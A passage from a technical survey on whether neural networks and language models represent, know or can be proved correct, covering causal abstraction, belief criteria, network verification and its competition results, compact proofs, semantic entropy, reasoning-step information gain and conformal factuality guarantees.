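The proof covers interventions that copy in values from runs on actual inputs, as in the door example. Since a hidden state identifies the input that produced it, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the value the algorithm would have at that point. It can then set the overwritten state to one that leads to the required output. The map can therefore succeed almost regardless of how the network itself solves the task.

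Philosophers faced a similar problem much earlier. Early accounts held that a physical system performs a computation if some mapping links the system's states to the computation's states, but a series of "triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Causal abstraction was meant to be stricter because it also requires the system to respond correctly to changes.

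A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity. One task had the same structure as the door example, with short lists of numbers in place of doors. Linear maps did worse in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, which seems to show where the network stores its intermediate results. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps. The most complicated maps scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random parameters.

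They also used small language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Given the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, although such models can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

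One of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on the task with lists of numbers did not fit the network. This algorithm copies the first list and does everything else in a single step. Its score stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which they attribute to the non-linear maps still being too small. So a map of limited size can fail, even though any network fits any algorithm when the maps are unlimited.

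### Restricting the mapping

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end, whereas a complicated non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start of training. The linear result therefore seems to reflect the model more closely. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task. There is also good evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which linear maps would miss.

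One could instead weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers have long debated the same trade-off for probes. They have proposed several measures of complexity but have not agreed on how much complexity to allow.

A stricter test of generalization seems more useful. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names to find the non-linear map and different names to test it, the map scored poorly. Its perfect scores had depended on testing it with the same names used to find it. Geiger and colleagues also think that we should decide which maps to admit by how well they generalize and predict. A good map should predict the effects of changes that weren't used to find it. This requirement excludes maps that only store answers, though it doesn't single out one correct map.

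*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) assumes that each concept already has its own block of coordinates, and determines which changes of coordinates are guaranteed to preserve every formal model built on those blocks. These changes can transform each block in any reversible way and then move coordinates to new positions, as long as one keeps track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any change that mixes blocks breaks at least one such model, though it may leave others intact.

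Their example of a harmful change uses two yes-or-no coordinates. In terms of doors, suppose the first records whether door A is locked and the second whether door B is. The change replaces the first with "A and B are in different states" and keeps the second. The new coordinates contain the same information, but setting A to unlocked without changing B now means writing a value that depends on B, instead of a fixed one, into the first coordinate. The concept "A is locked" also no longer has its own coordinate, because reading it takes both.

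This theorem explains why separate blocks are a sensible requirement, and a small experiment on artificial data showed that interventions could be transferred approximately from one network to another. The theorem doesn't remove the triviality objection, because it assumes that someone has already identified the right blocks and sets no limit on how complicated the transformation within a block can be.

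A successful intervention is therefore evidence about a network only when considered alongside the map, the limits on the search for that map, and the examples used to test it. Even then, these experiments concern one or two variables in a narrow task and are far from showing that a network assigns a set of possible worlds to every sentence.

### When is an internal state a belief?

A semantics gives the conditions under which "A is locked" is true, but a system can represent the sentence without accepting it. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), propose four criteria for deciding whether an internal state counts as a belief:

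| Criterion | What it asks of the internal state |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about matters on which the model should be well informed |
| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together, for instance by obeying the laws of probability |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across different subjects |
| Use | The model relies on it when producing its output |

Accuracy isn't enough, because a probe trained on true and false sentences may detect something that merely accompanies truth in those examples. It might separate true from false sentences about doors but fail on sentences about history. Coherence isn't enough either. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures inside a model to roughly satisfy the laws of probability. For example, a state that tracks a story character's beliefs could be as coherent as one that tracks what the model itself accepts.

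Uniformity helps with both problems. If the same state works across many subjects, researchers can reasonably use it to read off the model's beliefs about a new subject. The use criterion excludes information that is present in a hidden state but has no effect, and interchange interventions are one way to test for such an effect. Models can meet these criteria to different degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to be somewhere in the middle on uniformity.

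Not everyone would accept the criteria, because many philosophical accounts don't require a belief to have an internal representation. Smolin and Wilder's method, which infers degrees of belief from a model's answers and bets, fits those accounts better. The criteria rightly allow false beliefs, because a state can be accurate overall but wrong about door A.

### Telling belief from knowledge

Unlike belief, knowledge is factive, meaning that only true things can be known. A model that applied this distinction correctly would confirm that someone holds a belief even when the belief is false.

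*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun et al., 2024) introduces KaBLE, a set of 13 tasks that test this. Each task has one version built on facts and another built on falsehoods. In the simplest task, the model judges whether a statement is true. In others, it must confirm a belief that the user has just expressed, confirm one held by a third person called Mary or James, or work out which of the two holds it. Others test reasoning about one person's knowledge of what another knows. If James knows that Mary knows that A is locked, then applying the truth principle twice shows that A is locked.

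The models often failed to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false. Suppose a user writes that she believes door A is locked, although it is open, and asks whether she believes it is locked. The right answer is yes. A model that answers no has answered whether the door is locked instead of whether she believes it is.

This result applies to models available in 2024, and it has more than one explanation. The models may not have distinguished between someone believing a claim and the claim being true, or they may have made the distinction but treated the question as a request to correct the user, as a helpful assistant might. The test used only the verb "believe", which makes these explanations hard to separate.

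*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) varies the wording of its questions, using 18 verbs for expressing a belief and comparing instructions that require, permit or forbid the model to check the facts. It also tests an intervention on the model's attention while the model writes its answer. According to the paper's full title, whether models can handle beliefs and facts depends on how one phrases the question. In the logic of belief, an instruction to check the facts does not affect whether the user believes that A is locked. If such an instruction changes a model's answer, a correct answer under one wording is weak evidence that the model applies the rule in general, and a wrong answer is weak evidence that it lacks the distinction altogether.

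## What can be proved about a neural network?

Probes and interchange interventions test a network on a limited number of examples, so an untested example could still give a different result. Neural network verification covers every input in a chosen set, even if the set is infinite. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a specification, which is an exact statement of what the outputs must or must not be. It tries to prove that every input in the set produces an acceptable output, or to find a counterexample, an input that produces an unacceptable one. If it does neither in the time allowed, it returns "unknown".

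### A network with two inputs

Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between 0 and 1, that computes

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂)

The function max(0, z), called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Many networks consist mostly of weighted sums and ReLUs. For example, the network max(0, x − y) + y outputs the larger of its two inputs, x and y. For 0.7 and 0.2 it computes 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and for 0.2 and 0.7 it computes 0 + 0.7 = 0.7. If neither input exceeds 1, the output doesn't either, but a verifier has to prove this from the formula alone.

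The simplest method, interval bounds, keeps only the lowest and highest value that each number could have:

- x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1.
- x₂ lies between 0 and 1, so the second ReLU's output does too.
- The sum lies between 0 and 2.

This proves that y is at most 2, but the bound is too weak. For y to reach 2, x₂ would have to be 0 in the first ReLU and 1 in the second. Interval bounds miss this conflict because they treat the two ranges as unrelated.

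Linear bounds preserve part of the connection. When z is between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. The first ReLU's output is therefore at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, and

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5

To prove the exact limit, the verifier can split the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first ReLU outputs x₁ − x₂, so y = x₁ − x₂ + x₂ = x₁, which is at most 1.
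- If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU outputs 0, so y = x₂, which is also at most 1.

These cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. Splitting works here only because the verifier also keeps the exact expressions. With interval bounds, the first case would still give a limit of 2.

Verifiers do the same with larger networks, passing bounds from layer to layer (bound propagation). If the final bounds are too loose, they split the problem into cases and try again (branching). *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the condition for this method to be sound. At each step, the set the verifier computes must contain every value the network could produce, though it may contain others. If this larger set meets the specification, so does the network. If it doesn't, the network may still meet the specification, as with the limit of 2.

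### Why the cost can grow exponentially

The second ReLU needed no split, because x₂ is never negative. A ReLU may need a split only if its input could have either sign, but n such ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Each network in ACAS Xu, a well-known set of test networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, has 300 ReLUs. In the worst case that gives 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number and the same as the number of worlds for 300 doors. In practice, good bounds determine many of the signs and resolve many cases before every ReLU has been split.

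Probably no verification method is fast on every network, because verification problems can encode logic puzzles. Let a, b and c be 1 if doors A, B and C are locked and 0 if they are open. The condition "A is locked, or B is locked, or C is open" fails only in the world OOL. The ReLU max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 in that world and 0 in the other seven. A network can add up one such ReLU for each condition in a puzzle, and use a few more to detect inputs other than 0 and 1. Some valid input then gives a total of 0 exactly when all the conditions can hold together. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which would prove that P = NP.

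*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on a contest that included 100 of these puzzles, each with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved them all, so a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable at this size.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The contest's main track had 3,373 problems, each with its own time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching. It decided 3,164 of the problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. These are some of its results:

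| Networks | Parameters | Problems decided |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Most of the image problems concern local robustness. For example, each vision transformer problem is to determine whether the network's label for one picture stays the same if every pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. Another set covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. These guarantees cover only small changes to particular pictures, so even 18 out of 18 for VGG16 doesn't show that the network classifies photographs correctly in general.

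The table also shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, have outputs that are hard to bound because their attention mechanism combines numbers in more complicated ways than weighted sums and ReLUs. But the success rates aren't directly comparable, since the organizers of some problem sets removed the easy cases.

Branching, or splitting a problem into cases, matters mainly for proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, searched for counterexamples and computed bounds but never branched. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but proved only 544 properties.

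As in model checking, a claim that a property holds is harder to check than a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. The contest doesn't yet require verifiers to output a proof, so the organizers can catch a false claim only if they already know the answer or another entrant finds a counterexample. The verifier ACT, for example, reported that all 200 vision transformer properties hold, far more than the winner could prove. Nobody found a counterexample, but the problem set had been filtered to remove cases where a standard search finds one. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems, so its report alone is weak evidence that all 200 properties hold. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner had one such answer. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

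The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 3,108 problems with no wrong answers on record. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Rounding causes another difficulty. Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round at every step, so a result very close to a limit can depend on the software that runs the network.

### Attempts on language models

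VGG16 was the largest network in the contest. The largest model in Li's comparison of published sizes has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 11,000 times as many as VGG16. It also uses attention, which makes even small transformers hard to verify.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to certify that the most likely next token from GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, stays the same when the numbers representing the input change very slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. But it relies on multiplying an error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but tests showed that some of the certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, tests found no wrong certificates. This is good evidence that the certificates are right, but not a proof, because the safety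 factor was chosen by testing.

Verifiers can also check explanations of a language model. Researchers often replace part of a model with a network whose internal features are easier to label, then use the labels to explain what the model is doing. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a verifier to bound how far the replacement can differ from the original when words in a sentence are swapped for synonyms. For GPT-2, they found substantial differences in every layer. Retraining one replacement network with verification in mind cut the proven limit on the difference by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to remain after the swaps.

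Current verifiers can't carry useful bounds through the whole of a larger model, so each layer has to be verified separately, using a region around the hidden states at that layer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers on smaller vision models to find parts of a network that provably agree with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

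The verifiers in the contest work from a network's formula and require no explanation of how it solves its task. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether such an explanation makes proofs shorter. The researchers trained 151 very small, single-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so testing a model on all of them is just feasible. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the sequences.

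The researchers first worked out how the models do this. A model gives larger numbers more attention, multiplying it by about 3.4 for each step up, so 41 gets about 3.4 times as much as 40. It then copies the number with the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Each proof has two parts. One is a general argument that a certain calculation never gives a figure above a model's true accuracy, whatever its parameters are. The other is a record of running that calculation on a particular model. The second part is by far the longer one, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation:

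| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only simpler sequences | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The proof with 34 million operations uses the fact that the model has only a few separate paths from input to output. Gross and colleagues prove that the model gets a sequence such as 5, 9, 40, 12 right if it gets certain simpler sequences right. Each simpler sequence contains the largest number (40), the last number (12) and at most one of the others, as in 5, 5, 40, 12. There are far fewer of these simpler sequences to check.

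The shortest proof in the table also uses the attention pattern. Numbers well below the largest one get little attention, so the proof doesn't check them one by one. It assumes that they all harm the model's answer as much as the worst of them could. This saves work, but it counts as failures many sequences that the model gets right. The proved accuracy falls to 70.2%, although the model's actual accuracy hasn't changed.

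The researchers tried 102 proof strategies and found the same trade-off between the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Without one algebraic improvement, the proved accuracy dropped from 70.2% to 34.9%, and with some cruder approximations it was only 0.0003%. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

A mistaken explanation can weaken the bound here but can't make it false, because the general argument holds for any model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore proposes using compact proofs to evaluate explanations of how a network works. A good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof. This test is stricter than the interchange interventions used to test causal abstractions, because the bound covers every input. But the bound is on an average, so a proof of 95.3% accuracy doesn't identify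 which sequences the model gets wrong.

The main obstacle to using this method on larger models is the small errors that an explanation leaves out. In one case, the researchers approximated three matrices separately and had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof useless. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice.

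*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) addresses another obstacle, which is that people had to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a network trained to describe another network's hidden states, across several layers, as combinations of a small number of features. The paper shows how to turn any crosscoder into a proof about the network it describes. The error limit for layer l has the form

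ε_l ≤ K_l × ε_(l−1) + (new error at layer l)

where K_l is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, for example, an error at the start could grow by a factor of 1,024. For a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful limits within some layers, but none for the model as a whole. The paper also reports that earlier work on networks that learn group operations (a kind of abstract arithmetic) had obtained a tighter bound from a more detailed explanation, without making the proof longer.

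### What should the specification be?

Many of the things people want from AI systems are harder to write as a formula than "the output is the largest of four numbers". Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, explain that a verifier needs exact models of the system and its environment as well as an exact property to check. They give the example of the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects. Nobody has a formula that determines from an image's pixels whether it shows a person, and if we had one, we could use it in the car instead of the network.

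Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from a picture that a person has labelled. The specification requires only that nearly identical pictures get the same label, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian in a new picture.

Another approach replaces the missing formula with a second network. One set of problems in the verification contest concerns a network that draws road scenes with a vehicle at a requested distance. No formula gives the distance of a vehicle in a picture, so a second network estimates it, and the verifier checks whether the estimate is close to the requested distance. The winner decided 20 of these 21 problems. But a proof shows only that the estimate is close to the requested distance, and the vehicle in the picture could still be at a different distance.

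The same difficulty arises with language. The contest's sentence classifiers do tasks such as recognizing when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. To specify that rewording a question shouldn't change its classification, the designers generated paraphrases, converted each one into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing the results. The winner proved that the classifier treats the whole box correctly in 418 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may be a point in the box that doesn't correspond to any sentence, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside the box.

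Replacing a word with a synonym can also change a sentence's meaning, since few synonyms are interchangeable in every sentence. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of sentences after a single synonym swap. They treat this as a sign of fragility, but some of the changed predictions might be reasonable.

The property "says only what is true" is even harder to specify. For the three doors, we could write the full specification if the input included the actual state of the doors. For English, we have no list of possible worlds to start from, and the text a language model receives rarely determines what is true.

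Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of the part that learns. For a self-driving car, the specification could be "the car keeps a minimum distance from every object", which is precise and doesn't mention how the car recognizes people. This seems a good solution for machines whose actions have measurable effects, but it makes the model of the environment more important. A proof about the car needs assumptions about traffic, sensors and other drivers, and in a busy city it may be impossible to list everything that matters. Seshia and colleagues therefore propose looking for assumptions that the car can monitor as it drives, so that it can detect when the proof no longer applies. A system that answers questions has no equally obvious quantity to measure, so it may be more practical to check each answer than to prove something about all of them.

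### Can a verifier prove that a network knows something?

Epistemic model checkers can prove statements about what conventional machines know. *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2022) extends this to programs that test what an agent knows before acting. Its method translates questions about knowledge into ordinary first-order logic and passes them to automatic solvers. *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for checking statements that combine what agents know with what they can achieve together. Both methods apply to systems described by explicit rules, not to trained networks.

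*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) describes 2020 work in which Akintunde and colleagues verified agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network and choose actions by conventional rules. They turned each question into an optimization problem with some whole-number variables, which can represent the two cases of a ReLU. Their specifications were written in a logic that describes what agents can bring about over time but has no knowledge operator K.

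In principle, a verifier could also prove a claim about knowledge. Suppose a network labels camera images of door A as "locked" or "open", and we treat this label as its local state. When the label is "locked", the network knows that the door is locked only if no image of the open door could get that label. The verifier would therefore have to prove that the network never outputs "locked" for any image the camera could record while the door is open.

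The obstacle is again the specification, because nobody can write down the set of all images of an open door. A verifier could prove the claim for tiny changes to one photograph, but the camera will also record the door at night, in the rain and with someone standing in front of it.

The result also depends on what we count as the local state. If we choose the network's hidden state instead of its label, different images will usually produce different states. The network would then count as knowing that the door is locked whenever the image is enough to establish that it is, even if the network labels the image "open".

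## Does a measured amount of information or knowledge certify a conclusion?

Verifiers can't yet prove that a large language model's answers are true. Many researchers therefore measure something easier, such as the model's uncertainty or how much information each reasoning step adds, and use the result to decide which answers to accept. Such a measurement would certify a conclusion only if it gave someone else good grounds to accept the conclusion without trusting the system.

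### Uncertainty about meaning

A model that knows an answer should presumably give it every time, while a model that is making one up may give a different answer on each attempt. The entropy of the exact wording is a poor measure of this, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore calculate the entropy over meanings:

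1. Ask the model the same question several times. They used ten answers in most of their tests.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. Another language model judges this.
3. Find the probability P(c) of each group c by adding up the probabilities of its answers, or simply by counting its share of the answers.
4. Calculate the semantic entropy, SE = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c).

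*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example where this works well. A model with half a billion parameters answered a multiple-choice question five times and chose D, A, B, D and C. The four distinct answers have shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 1.922 bits, close to the maximum of 2 bits for four options. The right answer was B, so a user would have been right to distrust the model's first choice.

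Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found that wrong answers had higher semantic entropy than right ones in 79% of comparisons. The figure was 69% for the entropy of the exact wording and for a probe on the model's hidden state, and 70% for asking the model whether its answer was true. Some of the errors came from how the method grouped answers by meaning. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted two meanings, because the year doesn't entail the exact date.

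Those models are now old, and later results are mixed. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 measures of uncertainty on newer models. Two measures other than semantic entropy, which also compare repeated answers, did best overall, but results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), semantic entropy was right in only 48 to 59% of comparisons on four tasks, where chance is 50%. That test used the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, which Farquhar and colleagues had also tested. A good score on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence of how a measure will do on another.

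### When the answers agree on a falsehood

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a museum opened, and it gives the same wrong year nine times and the right year once. The semantic entropy is 0.469 bits, which is low, since an even split between two years would give 1 bit. It would also be 0.469 bits if nine answers were right and one was wrong. Entropy depends only on how many answers give each year, so no cut-off can separate these two cases. Ten identical wrong answers would get 0 bits, the best possible score.

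Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and state that it doesn't guarantee factuality. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." *HACK* (2025) reports such mistakes in Mistral models, as hallucinations with low semantic entropy, and finds more of them at a lower temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely tokens. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that the method fails because a model's probabilities compare an answer only with the other answers the model might give, not with the world.

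In long answers, one false claim can also make the next one predictable. A model that has invented a locksmith who fitted door A may describe his career quite consistently. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this effect in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. False claims that directly followed another false claim were nearly four times as common as the first false claims in a series, and their semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower. A filter based on semantic entropy would therefore tend to miss these more common false claims.

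A model's hidden states might reveal uncertainty that its answers don't. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe a small model that repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a maths question, although its hidden state resembled those associated with uncertainty. They point out that hidden states determine the probabilities of tokens, which determine the probabilities of meanings. By the data processing inequality, the hidden states can't contain less information than the answers. But a model that has learned a common misconception from its training text may show no sign of uncertainty anywhere in its network.

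Low semantic entropy can still be good evidence that an answer is correct, if the model is usually right when it answers that kind of question consistently. Someone has to check a sample of its answers to find out.

### Information added by a reasoning step

Another approach examines the reasoning instead of the answer. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, assume that each correct step should make the right final answer easier to predict. If Y is the right answer and X_j is the reasoning up to step j, then

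gain at step j = log p(Y | X_j) − log p(Y | X_{j−1})

They train a second model, the supervisor, to predict the right answer from unfinished reasoning, and use its predictions for the two probabilities. Averaged over many problems, the gain estimates the mutual information between the step and the answer, given the reasoning before it.

In one test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model calculated 3x, then 2y, then their sum. It got these steps right 80%, 98% and 42% of the time, and the average gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027. The gain was therefore lowest for addition, the step the model got wrong most often. A rival method, which predicts from unfinished reasoning whether the final answer will be right, gave 0.24 at every step because it had learned to predict failure from x and y alone, before the model had calculated anything.

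The results were less clear for maths solutions whose steps people had labelled:

| Label | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.168 |
| Neutral | −0.011 |
| Incorrect | 0.058 |

Incorrect steps added less information than correct ones, but still more than neutral ones. When Ton and colleagues used this information gain to classify individual steps, they caught 84% of the incorrect steps but also rejected 37% of the correct ones.

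An informative step isn't necessarily correct, even if correct steps are informative, as the method assumes. Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes. The result, 1/4, is right, so the supervisor can now predict the answer with near certainty and the gain is large. But the step is invalid, since the same trick turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. A step that asserts the right answer without argument would also score very well. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) reports that some solutions with correct final answers contained several incorrect steps.

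A valid step can also add no information, since an ideal reasoner already knows everything that follows from its premises, including in arithmetic. Ton and colleagues write the gain as Shannon's mutual information, but in such cases they measure how much easier a step makes it for their supervisor model to reach the answer. This is closer to usable information, and the same step could add nothing for a stronger supervisor that had already worked out the answer.

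Later work uses similar scores mainly to train models. *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) rewards steps that add information about the answer. It also uses the fact that a step can't add more information than its own entropy, so a completely predictable step must be redundant. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) compares how far a step shifts a model towards the right answer and towards wrong ones. *IG-Search* (2026) scores a web search by how much more probable the right answer becomes with the retrieved documents than with random ones. It calls this "information gain", but explains in a footnote that the quantity is a ratio of probabilities for one answer, not Shannon's measure.

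These rewards make sense in training, where the right answers are available. But someone who wants to check a new conclusion can't calculate the gain without already knowing whether the conclusion is right.

One could avoid this by measuring how much a step reduces the model's uncertainty (entropy) over all possible answers. *Think or Not?* (2025) calculates both this reduction and the gain towards the correct answer, and the two can differ sharply. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and two wrong ones 0.3 each. After another step, it gives one of the wrong answers 0.9 and the right one 0.1. Entropy drops from 1.571 to 0.469 bits, but the right answer becomes four times less likely, a gain of −2 bits.

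In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) investigated when a model's growing certainty, measured as falling entropy, goes with growing accuracy. In 16 open models, they found no reliable connection after basic training on text. The connection generally became stronger after further training on worked solutions or with rewards for reasoning, but could weaken again when the problems were too hard for the model. Falling entropy is therefore least trustworthy on difficult problems, where a reader would most want a check.

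### Removing claims until few errors remain

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, turn uncertain scores into a guarantee. Their method splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score, and removes those that score below a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of questions for which people have checked every claim in the answers.

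For each question in the sample, they find the lowest safe threshold, meaning that every claim that remains at this threshold, or at any higher one, is correct. Suppose there are nine such questions and the user accepts an error rate of 20%. The lowest safe thresholds, in order, are

0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.63, 0.78, 0.92

The rule is to take the number in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of questions, α is the accepted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here this is the eighth number, 0.78. A new question also has a lowest safe threshold, although nobody knows it. If the question comes from the same source, its threshold is equally likely to fall into any of the ten gaps before, between and after the nine known numbers. Eight of these gaps are below 0.78, so the probability that 0.78 is safe for the new question is 8/10. In general,

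P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

The method raised the share of GPT-4-written biographies without errors from 30% to 80%, and the share of error-free answers to a set of maths problems from 75% to 95%. It kept most of the claims in both cases.

The proof doesn't depend on what the scores mean, so random scores would give the same guarantee, although the method would then have to remove nearly all of the answer. Good scores let it keep more. The guarantee does depend on the people who checked the sample, and it is only as good as their checking. Mohri and Hashimoto count a claim as correct if a chosen reference, such as Wikipedia, supports it, so a false claim can pass if the reference contains the same error.

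This guarantee is an average over questions. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 99% of the filtered answers to them are free of errors. The method can then meet an overall target of 90% even if only 54% of the answers to hard questions are free of errors, and someone with a hard question gets the same certificate as everyone else. The guarantee also averages over the possible samples of checked questions, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too low.

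New questions must also resemble the sample. More exactly, the sample and the new question must be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models that receive reference texts along with the question, and found that the guarantee failed when the kind of question changed or distracting material was added.

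Changing a model's settings can invalidate a reliability estimate, even with the same questions. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied the temperature and the precision of the stored parameters in eight small models. Tests that used the same settings for the sample and the new questions substantially overstated how reliable the models would be under other settings.

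An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so a method can meet a strict target by deleting everything. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often led to empty answers, and proposed reporting how many answers keep at least one claim. Deleting only some of the claims can leave gaps in the answer. A language model can rewrite the remaining claims into fluent text, but according to *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), this may bring false claims back.

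The guarantee also doesn't cover the connection between claims. Suppose the building-control system argues that A is open, that B is locked if A is open, and that B is therefore locked. If the filter removes the second claim, the other two may both be true, but the conclusion no longer follows. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes that the original method scores claims independently, and develops a version for reasoning. Such versions have to track which claims depend on others.

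### Proving how much a program leaks

A measured amount of information can certify a conclusion when the conclusion is about that amount. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, proves limits on how much a program's visible output reveals about a secret. As *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) explains, the usual definition is

leakage = H(S) − H(S|O)

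Here S is the secret, O is what an attacker observes, and H may be Shannon's entropy or min-entropy. Min-entropy depends only on the attacker's best guess:

H_min(S) = −log₂ max p(s)

H_min(S|O) = −log₂ Σ p(o) max p(s|o)

The sum in the second line is the attacker's average chance of guessing the secret after seeing the output.

Take a cash machine that checks one guess at a four-digit PIN and shows "right" or "wrong". Suppose all 10,000 PINs are equally likely. The guess is right with probability 0.0001, and by Shannon's measure the leakage is the entropy of the machine's reply:

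−0.0001 log₂ 0.0001 − 0.9999 log₂ 0.9999 ≈ 0.0015 bits

By min-entropy, the leakage is much larger. Before the check, the attacker's best guess has a chance of 1 in 10,000. After it, he either knows the PIN or picks one of the remaining 9,999, so his chance is

0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 1/9,999 = 2/10,000

His chance has doubled, so the leakage is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If a security rule allows a leak of at most 0.01 bits, the cash machine fails by this measure but passes by the other.

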